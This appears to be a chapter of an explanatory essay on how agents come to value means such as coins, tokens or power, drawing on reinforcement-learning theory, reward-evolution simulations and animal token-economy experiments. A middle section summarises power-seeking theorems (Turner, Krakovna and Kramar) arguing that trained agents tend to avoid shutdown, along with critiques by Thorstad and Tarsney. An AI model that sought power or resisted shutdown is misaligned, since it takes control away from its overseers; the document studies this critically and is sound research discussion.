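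Empowerment doesn't depend on what things are good for, which is also its main weakness as an account of what learners come to want. A token that can be exchanged for any of three worthless trinkets gives the traveller 1.58 bits, the same as the coin, but its average value is 0. Prices don't affect empowerment either. If shops took 90 percent of the coin's value, she would still have 1.58 bits, but the coin would be worth only 0.1 to her and she would be better off with a loaf.

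We could use this to find out what motivates an agent. An agent with a built-in drive for empowerment should keep collecting trinket tokens, whereas one that has learned from rewards should lose interest in them.

Researchers who work on empowerment know about this gap. David Abel of Google DeepMind has proposed a more general version of empowerment, along with its mirror image, plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. Hadi's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)* reports a discussion in which Abel considered treating reward as a special part of what the agent observes. Abel said this would not capture whether the agent was using its influence to pursue a goal, and he did not yet have a full solution.

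Turner and colleagues raise a different problem: empowerment depends only on what the agent perceives at the end of a fixed number of steps. For example, two guests might each have two possible breakfasts and two possible suppers. One chooses each meal freely, but the other's choice of breakfast determines their supper. The guests score the same whether we measure at breakfast or at supper, although the first has more control over the day.

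### Averaging over goals an agent might have

Turner and colleagues' own measure, POWER, includes rewards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

- R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. It plays the role of the goal g.
- V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, meaning the total discounted reward that an agent starting there would get if it acted as well as possible for R.
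- R(s) is the reward for being in s to begin with.
- E_R is the average over a range of reward functions.

The main term in the formula, E_R[V*_R(s, γ)], is the traveller's average again, but uses the best possible results instead of her actual ones. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because an agent has no control over where it already is. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without it, the total for an agent that never stops collecting rewards would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

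These corrections make no difference in the coin example if whatever the traveller ends up with keeps bringing its reward at every later step. Averaged over her three equally likely needs, bread then has a POWER of 1/3 and the coin has a POWER of 0.9 for any discount factor, the same as her stored values.

The match depends on which goals we include. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we might give every possible possession a random reward between 0 and 1. A state that leads only to itself then has a POWER of 1/2. A coin that can be exchanged without loss for any one of three things has a POWER of 3/4, because that is the average of the highest of three random numbers. But the trinket token also scores 3/4, since a random reward function is as likely to favour trinkets as medicine. POWER differs between the coin and the token only if the goals we include reflect something about what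 the agent needs. A learner gets this information from its own rewards.

Another difference is that POWER assumes the agent always makes the best possible choices. Turner and colleagues note that some sequence of choices would lead you to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. So they also define a version that uses the best policy the agent knows. In one of their examples, an agent can go left, where two destinations are easy to reach, or right, where there are three, but two of those each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. Going right gives more POWER, but an agent that hasn't discovered those two actions is better off going left.

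This version is closer to a learned value, because someone who hasn't learned that a library card also gives access to the music archive won't value the card for that reason.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the coin example, one thing is useful for several goals in one small world. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states and collects rewards.

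*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the argument by rearranging rewards in the video game Pac-Man. The character is next to a ghost and can reach three final outcomes: dying at once, eating a cherry or eating an apple. Suppose some goal gives these outcomes the values 10, 5 and 0. We can rearrange the values in six ways. Dying gets the 10 in two of them, and staying alive is best in the other four. The same count holds for any three different numbers.

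Turner and colleagues proved that when one state's options include a copy of another's, with the states relabelled, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less. Under some further conditions, the action that keeps more options open is also optimal for at least as many rearrangements as the alternative. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid ending up in any particular final state. Shutdown is usually a single final state, so avoiding it tends to be optimal.

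However, the option with the highest average value may not be the best one for most goals. Suppose the traveller could have a bag of bread and medicine, worth 1 for two of her three needs and 0 for the other, an average of about 0.67. The coin is worth more on average, but the bag is better for most of her needs. A learner with one stored value follows the average, so it would choose the coin. Turner and colleagues give a similar example with two paths. The path with more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, is optimal for only a third of reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

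More importantly, the theorems are about optimal policies, and an optimal policy need not contain any learned preference for power. An agent that acts optimally to get bread takes a coin only when that is the best way to get bread, so it doesn't need a stored value like the traveller's. The theorems explain why the same means would be useful to agents with different goals, but they don't show that any learner will become attached to those means.

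Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli later showed that the counting argument requires only retargetability, a weaker condition than optimality. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if, for every setting that makes it produce the narrower choice, other settings redirect it to the wider one. A procedure that picks outcomes at random meets this condition trivially, but one that always steers Pac-Man into the ghost, whatever its settings, does not. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because developers want to direct a system to many tasks. They also note that a trained system does not necessarily adopt its reward function as its goal.

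In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) deal with that last point by considering every goal that would have made the agent's behaviour in training optimal. They then put the agent in an entirely new situation, where it can shut down or carry on.

Since the agent has never visited any of the states it can now reach, changing their rewards doesn't affect how well a goal fits the training. Suppose a goal favours shutdown, and its reward for shutting down is swapped with its reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting. The new goal favours carrying on, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly instead of only once. If there are n suitable states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90 percent when n is 9.

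Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions this result requires. The agent must learn a goal, training must pick that goal at random from those that fit its training, and the agent must care enough about later rewards. No rewards can be negative, and none of the states from training can be reachable from the new situation. Random selection is the assumption most at odds with learning from experience. The traveller comes to value the coin because it was repeatedly useful to her, not because that preference was picked at random from those that fit her past.

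### How far the theorems reach

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that counting the ways goals could be rearranged reveals little about any actual agent. Thorstad gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding more ways to harm her would create more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime any more likely. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues' model includes neither training nor the learning of values, so it can't show which rearrangements could realistically occur.

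In another objection, Thorstad imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favour going there, so designers could easily contain a dangerous agent. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as much the same, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour, and we can't conclude much from shutdown being only one state.

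Averaging over experience avoids both objections, because it counts the goals a learner has had. However many states Dreamland contained, it would have a stored value of zero for a learner that had never found any reward there. But this also means that we can't work out what a particular system will have learned to value from a theorem about random goals. We need to know its training tasks. Turner sketches a scenario like the one in the first section, in which agents trained on a broad range of tasks learn to prioritise survival and resources, but he calls it implausibly specific and offers it only as an illustration.

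Thorstad also distinguishes what would help an agent from what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if it were safe, because other people's welfare matters too. The same is true of learned preferences. The traveller values a coin about 0.57 more than a loaf, but that is no reason to expect her to do something she values at −100 to get the coin. Thorstad mainly concludes that neither the theorems nor a leading informal argument shows that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. This conclusion is compatible with AI systems wanting more resources in ordinary ways.

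The philosopher Christian Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems' general idea. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops the assumption that agents maximise a sum of rewards over time. It compares situations by the sets of lotteries they offer, where a lottery gives the probability of each possible outcome. If one situation offers everything that another does and more, an agent whose goals we don't know is more likely to choose it. If the extra options extend the set in every direction, any agent that isn't completely indifferent will prefer the larger set and will accept at least a small risk to get it. More money, energy or computing power might have this effect, although Tarsney admits that this takes a lot of idealisation.

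Real choices rarely come in this form, because gaining some options usually means giving up others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations in a way that predicts what an unknown agent will probably choose. With three outcomes, the proof compares two situations:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other two are then equally likely.
- In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 3/5, and the other two then have a chance of 1/5 each.

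An agent that is happy with any outcome but one gets an expected value of 1 from the first situation and 4/5 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. We therefore need to know which kind of agent it is to predict which situation it will choose. The traveller's values also depend on her needs, and the coin does well only because it serves all of them at a low cost.

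The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty could not do better in any other situation, whatever it wanted. Tarsney therefore thinks the usefulness of power is a better guide to the behaviour of AI systems with a real chance of near-total control. It would be a much weaker guide in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals, and pursuing power is risky and rules out a quiet private life.

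## How does a learned preference differ from a built-in reward?

A built-in reward trains a learner's stored values, and a learned preference is one of those values. Experience can therefore change the preference but not the reward.

The traveller from the previous section came to value a coin at 0.9 because of what it bought. A second traveller's brain also produces a reward of 0.3 each time she gets a coin, whether or not she can spend it. Both correct their values at the end of each day, with a step size of 0.1.

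| Value of a coin | Learned preference only | With a built-in reward of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before her first coin | 0 | 0 |
| After one coin that she couldn't spend | 0 | 0.03 |
| After years of spending coins | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Ten days after the shops close for good | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Years after the shops close | 0 | 0.30 |

The two women behave much the same while the shops are open. They behave differently before coins have been useful to either of them, and once they no longer are.

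### Five tests

A built-in reward works on first contact, as sugar does for a baby. We can therefore distinguish it from a learned preference by checking whether someone wanted the thing before it had ever been useful to them, even if they had already encountered it.

This test helped to overturn the psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory that every motive either serves a bodily need or gets its force from being paired with one. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues list some of the findings that conflicted with the theory. Hungry rats sometimes explored a new space instead of eating, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar to look out of a window. Children start exploring very soon after birth, which leaves them little time to learn that exploring leads to food.

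But some inborn wants, such as sexual desire, appear only after a person has had years to learn. Changes with age are also hard to interpret. *Ontogenetic shifts in male mating preference and morph-specific polyandry* reports that male damselflies start out preferring females with male-like colouring and lose this preference as they mature. The study favours learning as the explanation, but a short habituation treatment had no effect on the males, so the loss may instead be part of maturing.

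Learning can also be so quick that it looks inborn. Rats easily connect a stomach upset with something they tasted earlier, but not with a light or a sound. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives this as an example of prepared learning, in which evolution has made some things easier to learn than others. The rat inherits a readiness to learn the distaste but still has to acquire it through experience.

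The second test is whether the want fades when the thing no longer brings a reward. In one experiment, fruit flies learned to avoid a food odour that came with a bitter taste. *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition* reports that when the experimenters moved the bitterness to the other food, the flies reversed their preference faster than they had formed it. By contrast, Singh and colleagues note that the chance to explore stays attractive without any further pairing with food or comfort.

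A want that seems to have faded may only be dormant, as with the mice in an earlier section that recovered a response within a few trials. Other learned wants persist because acting on them prevents the experience that would weaken them. For example, someone who crosses the road to avoid every dog won't find out that most dogs are harmless.

The third test, devaluation, is easy to misread because a quick version can't distinguish a habit from a built-in reward. Suppose both travellers hear that the shops have closed. Someone who had only reasoned that coins were useful would stop taking them at once. These two keep reaching for them, and for the first few days nobody could tell which of them has the built-in reward. The quick test therefore separates only reasoning from the other two explanations. To separate those two, an experimenter has to keep handing out the useless coins and see where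 their value to each traveller levels off. The usual test withholds the outcome, so it can't show where that value settles.

An inborn want can also disappear immediately, because many inborn wants depend on the state of the body. For example, few people want a second dinner right after the first.

Fourth, a learned want should depend on the learner's surroundings. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* describes flies that had eaten good apple-flavoured food and bad orange-flavoured food. In a greenhouse, they were more likely than flies with the opposite experience to fly toward the smell of apple. Even a want that everyone shares, such as wanting to leave a room by the door, may be learned, because people everywhere learn many of the same facts.

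The last test is whether a want varies between individuals according to their histories, as it should if it is learned. Genes complicate this test by affecting how fast people learn. With a step size of 0.1, the first traveller needs seven days of spending to get more than halfway to her final value for coins. A sister who had inherited a step size of 0.2 would need four. A study of families might then find that a liking for coins is partly heritable, although nobody in the family has a gene that makes coins rewarding.

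Inborn wants vary too. *Are Drosophila preferences for yeasts stable or contextual?* reports that six months of selection made fruit flies attracted to a yeast their ancestors had not preferred. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, warn that sorting behaviour into learned and innate ignores how the two may affect each other's evolution. Tests of whether a want is inborn are more convincing in combination. For example, the case for an inborn wish to explore is good because the wish appears early and does not fade.

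### Searching for the best reward

In a simulation, researchers know which rewards are built in because they programmed them. They can then ask which rewards evolution would favour.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, created worlds in which an agent could gain "fitness", their stand-in for offspring, only by eating. To test whether the best reward function would reward only eating, they tried thousands of reward functions. For each one, they put new agents in randomly chosen worlds, let them learn by trial and error for their whole lives, and averaged the fitness they gained. The agents received the rewards but not the fitness score.

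The first world was a grid of 36 squares, divided by barriers into four rooms. Food was always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners differed from world to world. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, an agent became thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step.

The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. Under the best one, a hungry agent received −0.05 per step when it was also thirsty and −0.01 when it was not, so relieving thirst was worth 0.04 per step. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalised thirst. But when a function rewarded being free of thirst too highly, agents spent so much time drinking that they didn't eat enough.

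In the second world, the food was in two boxes. A closed box always held food, and opening it gave the agent one step to eat before the food escaped. An open box closed again with a probability of 0.1 per step. This time the search covered 54,000 reward functions.

When food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward function gave a hungry agent 0.1 for having just opened a box, or 0.2 if the other box was already open. It gave small penalties for all other hungry states. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes, which took less time than waiting for one to close. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stood by one box and waited.

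Singh and colleagues also ran a harsher version in which lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The best reward function still gave 0.04 more reward for opening them than for other hungry states. Agents with this reward spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, and in doing so they learned how to reach and open them. When food appeared, they could eat at nearly full speed, while the food-only agents had to start learning.

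The later paper by Singh and colleagues added a world with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. After the agent ate the worm, another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could plan ahead but couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. The researchers let the reward include a novelty bonus equal to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation. The bonus was 0 for repeating an action immediately and 0.9 for repeating it after ten steps. The best reward function gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147.

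| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty | 408.7 |

The agent that valued only food did far worse than one that valued nothing. It kept expecting worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck and stopped searching.

These results are limited because the search could reward only things the researchers had made available. They included novelty because they expected it to help, and they set how quickly the boxes closed so that running between them would be worthwhile. The simulations show that rewarding a means can work better than rewarding only the end, but not how often this happens in nature.

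Other searches have reached compatible results. Barto (2010) started with random rewards in the food-and-water and boxes worlds, improved them gradually, and also found rewards that worked well. In Kanagawa and Doya's *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), simulated agents lived, reproduced and died, and each child inherited its parent's reward function with some mutations. Positive rewards for food evolved. Researchers are still developing the method. In *Habitats* (2026), the rewards are small pieces of Python code that evolve over generations, and each new piece is used to train a new agent from scratch.

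### Why the best rewards paid for means

An agent that could work out the best behaviour for itself would not need a reward for opening boxes. Singh and colleagues say that a food-only reward would have been enough in their boxes world if the agents had lived long enough, in stable conditions, to learn that behaviour, but the agents did not live that long. In the corridors, the agents struggled because they couldn't remember where they had already looked.

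*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this explanation by making the worm visible and varying how many steps ahead the agent could plan. The worm was never more than eight steps away. With no planning, the agent moved at random and no reward could help. When it could plan eight steps ahead, rewarding only food was the best choice. Between these extremes, the novelty bonus helped a great deal, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning.

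In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues hid the worm again and compared the novelty-seeking agent with one that kept track of where the worm might be. With a simple bonus for novelty, the first agent ate 0.075 worms per step, about 65 percent of the second agent's 0.115.

The bonuses also differ from the safe kind of reward shaping described earlier, which only changes the values a learner starts with. Experience eventually overrides those starting values. If the agents in the harsh boxes world had only started life with a high value for opening boxes, 10,000 steps of empty boxes could have erased it before the food arrived. A built-in reward lasts, but it also changes the agent's goal.

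The economists Rayo and Robson (2012) ask the same question about people in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*. They want to explain why evolution didn't make us want only offspring and treat food as a means to them. Their answer is that useful information comes from two sources. Information that food helps has accumulated through natural selection over many generations, and each person would waste a lot of effort discovering it alone. Information about where the food is today comes from what each person can see. Since nobody is born knowing that food helps, a taste for food has to take the place of that knowledge. In their model, inherited information gets more weight the more reliable it is compared with the individual's own.

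### When a want should be built in

In the simulations, the best built-in rewards were for actions that helped in every world, such as drinking or opening boxes. Each agent had to learn what differed between worlds, such as which corner the water was in. So whether a built-in reward works better than a learned preference depends first on whether the means stays useful from one generation to the next. It also depends on how long the agent lives and how long the benefit takes to arrive, and a rough calculation shows how these factors combine.

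Suppose an animal has T chances in its life to use some means. In generations where the means is useful, each use gains 1, and in the others each use loses 1. A learner gains nothing from its first n chances but by then knows whether the means is useful. An animal with an inborn want uses the means every time, whatever happens. If the means is useful in a proportion q of generations, the inborn want gains qT − (1 − q)T on average, and learning gains q(T − n). As long as n is no greater than T, the inborn want does better when

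q > T/(T + n)

| Chances in a life (T) | Chances needed to learn (n) | An inborn want is better if the means is useful in more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% of generations |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% of generations |
| 100 | 50 | 67% of generations |
| 1,000 | 500 | 67% of generations |

A short life favours the inborn want, because learning takes up a larger share of it. A delayed payoff does too, because value has to pass back through more steps to reach the means, which makes n larger. The thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, since real animals can partly override their inborn wants and real learners make harmful mistakes.

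An essay in the magazine Asterisk about Byrnes's work argues that if the brain rewarded only survival and reproduction, the signal would come too late, because an animal would die or fail to mate before it could learn anything. Rewards for food, warmth and play arrive early enough for the animal to learn from them.

A variable environment can favour both learning and built-in rewards if some of its features vary while others stay the same. Eliassen (2009) modelled animals searching for food and found that learning had the greatest advantage over fixed rules where conditions changed over time and differed from place to place. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* lists varied and changing environments, along with short lives, as cases where a search for better built-in rewards might be especially useful. In the example of the boxes, learning was necessary because they moved from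 world to world, but a reward for opening them was still worthwhile because they were always the place to find food.

Evolution can also take an intermediate route by making a useful lesson easier to learn. *Origins of Knowledge* describes experiments in which Dunlap and Stephens paired a nasty taste with either a colour or an odour over dozens of generations of fruit flies. The results supported the idea that a species becomes better at learning the kinds of associations that were reliable for its ancestors.

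### Food, status, curiosity and money

Food is the easiest case for a built-in reward because it has been useful in every generation, and its effect on how many grandchildren someone has comes too late for anyone to learn from. People can then learn where food is and how to get it. The drawback is that the reward makes people want food for its own sake. In Rayo and Robson's model, individuals would give up some expected offspring for more to eat. Rayo and Robson cite the fall in birth rates as incomes rose as evidence that people make this kind of trade.

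It is harder to tell whether the want for status is learned or built in. High rank has probably helped people for as long as they have lived in groups, and some of its benefits take years to arrive, which makes them hard to learn from and favours an inborn want. But the signs of rank differ between a fishing village and a law firm, and a built-in reward can respond only to what an inborn circuit can detect. A reasonable guess is that any built-in reward responds to something simple and constant, such as how other people look at us or treat us, and that we learn the rest. Rayo and Robson cite a list of primary wants that includes prestige, but its inclusion doesn't establish that the want is inborn. A later section applies the tests to status and control in people.

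Curiosity looks like a good candidate for a built-in reward. Finding things out is useful in almost any environment, but the benefit may come much later and in a form nobody could have predicted. A beginner also can't learn that information is valuable until it has found something out.

Byrnes thinks that designers would have to build curiosity into an AI system early in training, but could probably switch it off later. A system that already knows a lot about the world and is trying to invent a better solar cell probably wouldn't need an innate curiosity drive, because it could have learned from experience that looking for new information and surprises tends to work. Early in training, it would have no such experience. Byrnes also doubts that curiosity would be enough by itself, since an agent might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds. It would probably also need some inborn interest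 in people, language or technology.

The planning experiment by Sorg and colleagues fits Byrnes's claim, because the novelty bonus stopped helping once the agent could plan all the way to the food. The claim would fail for an agent like the one in the corridor world, which needed the bonus all its life because worms kept appearing in new places and it never became able to keep track of them. Whether designers could safely switch curiosity off would depend on how well the agent had learned to judge when information was worth getting.

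The two kinds of curiosity can produce identical behavior. One way to tell them apart would be to put the agent somewhere with endless novelty but nothing useful. An agent with only the learned strategy should gradually stop exploring, or stop at once if it reasons that exploring can't help. An agent with the built-in drive would keep exploring as long as it found anything new.

Money, unlike food, is too recent and takes too many forms for evolution to have built in a reward for it. People use it thousands of times and see the benefit within minutes, so they need few of those uses to learn what it does. Rayo and Robson call it perhaps the most salient example of something people want only as a means. They mention that researchers thought brain scans could not distinguish responses to money from responses to sex until Sescousse and colleagues found subtle differences in 2010. A strong brain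 response is therefore poor evidence that a want is inborn.

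## How do tokens and money gain value for animals and people?

The clearest evidence about how a worthless object gains value comes from animals, because an experimenter can control every occasion on which the object is useful to them. An animal that has never seen a poker chip has no use for one. If it starts working for chips after the experimenter makes them exchangeable for food, we know it wants them because of that exchange. Nobody can control people's experience with money in this way.

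Psychologists call a token of this kind a conditioned reinforcer. It strengthens whatever behaviour produces it, but only because the animal has repeatedly received it along with a reward. A token that has led to several kinds of reward is a generalised conditioned reinforcer, and money is the usual human example.

### Chimpanzees with poker chips

In the 1930s, John Wolfe trained six young chimpanzees at Yale to use a vending machine that released one grape for each white poker chip. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work, describes how a six-year-old male named Moos watched the experimenter insert one chip. Moos then picked up another from the floor, pushed it into the slot and put a hand in the food cup to wait for the grape.

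The chimpanzees cared little for the chips at first and preferred toys, but they wanted chips once they had used them to get grapes. Wolfe also scattered brass slugs among the chips. The slugs fitted the slot but released nothing. The first time, the animals grabbed both. Within a few days all of them could tell the difference, and three females who shared a cage stole white chips from one another and left the brass slugs on the floor. A general liking for small round objects, inborn or not, would not explain this.

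Wolfe next tested whether the animals would work for chips. He taught them to lift a weighted handle for a grape, then replaced the grapes with chips they could spend later. They worked as readily for chips as for grapes, even when the handle was very heavy, and did nothing when the machine held only slugs. In 1937 John Cowles reported that chimpanzees could also learn something new when rewarded with tokens. They learned which of two objects to choose when a correct choice earned only a token, which they exchanged for food afterwards.

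The animals differed in how long they would wait to spend their chips. A male named Velt worked hard if he could run to the vending machine with each chip, but stopped working when he had to hold his chips for an hour. Moos and a female named Bimba kept working for chips they could not spend until the next day. But when Wolfe set the vending machine to release the grape several minutes after the chip went in, Moos shook the machine. He had learned to expect a wait before spending a chip, but the grape had always come immediately after he spent it.

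Moos and Bimba also piled up chips. In one ten-minute session, Moos lifted an 18-pound handle until he had 185 chips, brushing each one to the floor to save time. Both animals gradually slowed down, and Wolfe suspected that their growing piles were the reason. To test this, he gave Moos 30 chips before the next session, and Moos lifted the handle only 13 times. Repeated tests gave the same result, whereas Moos almost always lifted it at least 100 times when he started with no chips.

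Chips were evidently worth less to Moos when he already had some. But the size of the pile can't be the whole explanation, because he stopped at 43 chips when he started with 30 and went far past 43 when he started with none. Perhaps having no chips also motivated him to work. Each chip still bought a grape, so a large pile alone doesn't show that Moos wanted chips for anything else.

### Did the chimpanzees know what a chip was for?

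The chimpanzees might have come to value the chips themselves, or they might have wanted grapes and known they could get them with chips. Wolfe's later tests are relevant to this question because he introduced chips that bought different things.

DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy*, summarise one of these tests. Wolfe had three chimpanzees choose repeatedly between yellow chips, which bought water, and black chips, which bought peanuts. The chimpanzees had gone 16 hours without food or without water, and Wolfe switched which one they lacked every two days. All three generally chose the chip that bought what they lacked. If each colour had held a single fixed value for them, they would have kept choosing the same one.

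Another kind of chip bought a ride back to the home cage on the experimenter's shoulders. Some of the chimpanzees never used it and seemed content to stay in the experimental room. A female named Bula seems to have wanted this chip when she wanted to leave. Once, while she was buying grapes, the experimenter put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged around it, took one of these chips to the slot by the door and jumped onto the experimenter's back. Before she learned about the chips, she had once heard her closest friend crying in the living quarters, strained at the door handle and refused to work. When she heard the crying again weeks later, she fetched a chip instead of pulling at the handle.

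Whether Velt collected chips also depended on which other chimpanzee was with him. When he picked up chips in Moos's presence, Moos took them before Velt could spend them. After this happened a few times, Velt left chips on the floor whenever Moos was around, but he took the best ones for himself when he was with Bimba.

Learning to use tokens doesn't require much intelligence. Some writers took the vending machine as evidence that chimpanzees could use a chip as a symbol. In Chapter 21 of *Cumulative Record*, the behaviourist B. F. Skinner recalls training a rat to do something similar, to show that ordinary conditioning was enough. His experiment showed that an animal can learn to use tokens without understanding them as symbols. But Bula may have learned differently, since her use of the chip in a new emergency looks more like means-end reasoning than most of what a rat does with a lever.

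A capuchin monkey named Trader gives some evidence on the other side. According to Natural History, Trader lived at the San Diego zoo and offered visitors stones and wisps of straw in exchange for peanuts. A psychologist bought him and taught him to use coloured chips. He liked the white ones best, which bought banana. But he also kept bringing green chips, which bought bread he refused to eat, and yellow ones, which bought nothing. He usually did this after a large helping of a food he liked.

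According to the magazine, Trader handed over chips when he was full because he enjoyed making a deal. But handing things over may simply have gained a value of its own because it had so often brought him food, at the zoo and in the laboratory. He also had little to lose by giving up a useless chip.

### How much like money is a monkey's token?

People know that three small coins can be worth more than one large one. They also save money for later and accept it from strangers. In *Non-human primate token use shows possibilities but also limitations*, Beran and Parrish (2021) ask how well other primates can do each of these things with tokens.

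Capuchin monkeys have trouble adding up the value of several tokens. In one experiment, ten capuchins learned that one kind of token bought three pieces of food and another bought one. They then chose between a single three-piece token and one to five one-piece tokens. Four of the monkeys chose whichever option bought more food. Another four preferred the three-piece token even to four or five one-piece tokens, and the last two chose the larger number of tokens even when it bought less food.

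Evans and colleagues ran a similar test with capuchins and chimpanzees. Both species could compare one high-value token with visible food, so they knew roughly what the token was worth. But when they had to choose between one high-value token and several low-value ones, two of the four chimpanzees had some success and none of the capuchins did.

An animal that stores one value for each kind of token, and then reaches for the most attractive token in view, would make the first group's mistake. It would want the three-piece token because that token has the higher stored value, without comparing the totals. The stored value is enough to make the animal work for tokens, but to choose well between them it must also compare totals.

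Keeping tokens for later is also a harder test than spending them at once. Beran and Parrish point out that an animal that exchanges each token immediately may only be making a conditioned response, whereas money has to hold its value until it is spent. Moos and Bimba passed this test, but Velt did not. Most capuchins and macaques have failed a harder version, in which they had to collect tokens before anyone offered to trade.

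Animals can come to value tokens they have never spent. In *Socially Learned Preferences for Differentially Rewarded Tokens in the Brown Capuchin Monkey* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2004), capuchins that already knew how to trade watched another monkey exchange two unfamiliar tokens, one for a better food than the other. The watchers came to prefer the more valuable token, but they did not when they saw the tokens paired with the foods without another monkey involved.

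The watchers saw the token and the food together in both cases, but their preference changed only when another monkey made the trade. This fits poorly with an account in which value spreads simply because one thing comes before another. The watchers may have paid more attention to another monkey, or learned what one can do with the token. In either case, a preference that seems to come from an animal's own long experience can come from watching another animal.

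### A token that buys both food and water

Most of the chips in Wolfe's experiments could be exchanged for only one thing, whereas money buys nearly everything. Skinner argued in 1953 that this wider use should make money a stronger and more durable reinforcer than a token for food alone, because its owner will almost always need something it can buy.

The argument is plausible, but for decades almost nobody tested it. Two early attempts in the 1960s found only weak and short-lived effects, perhaps because the signal meant to serve as a general token appeared only briefly and was gone by the time the reward came. DeFulio and colleagues write that none of the dozens of token experiments with animals since Wolfe had addressed the question.

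One experiment used a pigeon chamber with a food dispenser on one wall and a water dispenser on the opposite wall. The tokens were small lamps that lit up when a pigeon pecked a key. Green lamps bought food, red lamps bought water, and white lamps bought either. To spend its tokens, the pigeon first had to peck another key a set number of times.

In the first main comparison, the six pigeons were short of water but had unlimited grain in their home cages. They earned plenty of white tokens and spent 92 percent of them on water. So a token that buys two things still motivates an animal that lacks only one of them.

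On the water side of the chamber, the pigeons could earn either a red or a white token with one peck, and both bought the same amount of water. A thirsty bird with all the grain it wanted had no practical reason to prefer white. Yet the birds earned an average of 3.65 white tokens for every red one, which suggests that the white token kept some extra value from its connection with food.

Individual birds varied widely around the average. The ratio was about 10 to 1 in one bird and roughly 1 to 3 in another. Four birds tended to prefer white, one preferred red at first but less strongly later, and one shifted from white to red. The white key was on the right and the red key on the left, so a preference for one side or colour may have contributed. In a separate experiment, with all three tokens at one peck each, the birds had no consistent preference.

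DeFulio and colleagues see stronger evidence in a test that varied how many pecks each kind of token required. When white tokens required more pecks, the pigeons earned fewer of them and more of the single-purpose red and green ones. The reverse happened when red and green tokens required more. Hungry birds stopped earning single-purpose tokens when each required 25 pecks, but in some cases they did not stop earning white tokens until each required 100.

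However, the white token was also more useful in this test. It could do everything the green token did, and it was the only token that could get a hungry bird food on the water side, where the birds spent half of each session and could not earn green tokens. A pigeon that had no special liking for white and simply earned whatever would feed it would also have worked harder for white.

In *Pigeons’ Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers*, Tan and Hackenberg (2015) made the white token more like money. Six new pigeons used a touchscreen. In the tests with white tokens, they got their food and water for the day within the three-hour session, so they might be hungry, thirsty or both. The number of pecks required rose from one to as many as 1,500.

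The birds worked hardest for food tokens, although Skinner's view implied that they would work hardest for white ones. As each token requires more pecks, an animal at first pecks more in total to keep up its intake, but beyond some point its total pecking starts to fall. On a standardised scale, that point averaged 331 for food tokens, 215 for white tokens and 99 for water tokens. The birds earned more white tokens on average than food or water tokens only when tokens required the fewest pecks.

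The researchers then offered the tokens in pairs at equal prices:

| Choice | Preferred token | What the birds mostly bought with white tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Food or water | Food | – |
| Food or white | Food | Water |
| Water or white | White | Food |

White tokens ranked between food and water tokens because the birds used them to get whichever good the other available token could not buy. As the last column shows, they used white tokens for water when food tokens were available and for food when water tokens were available.

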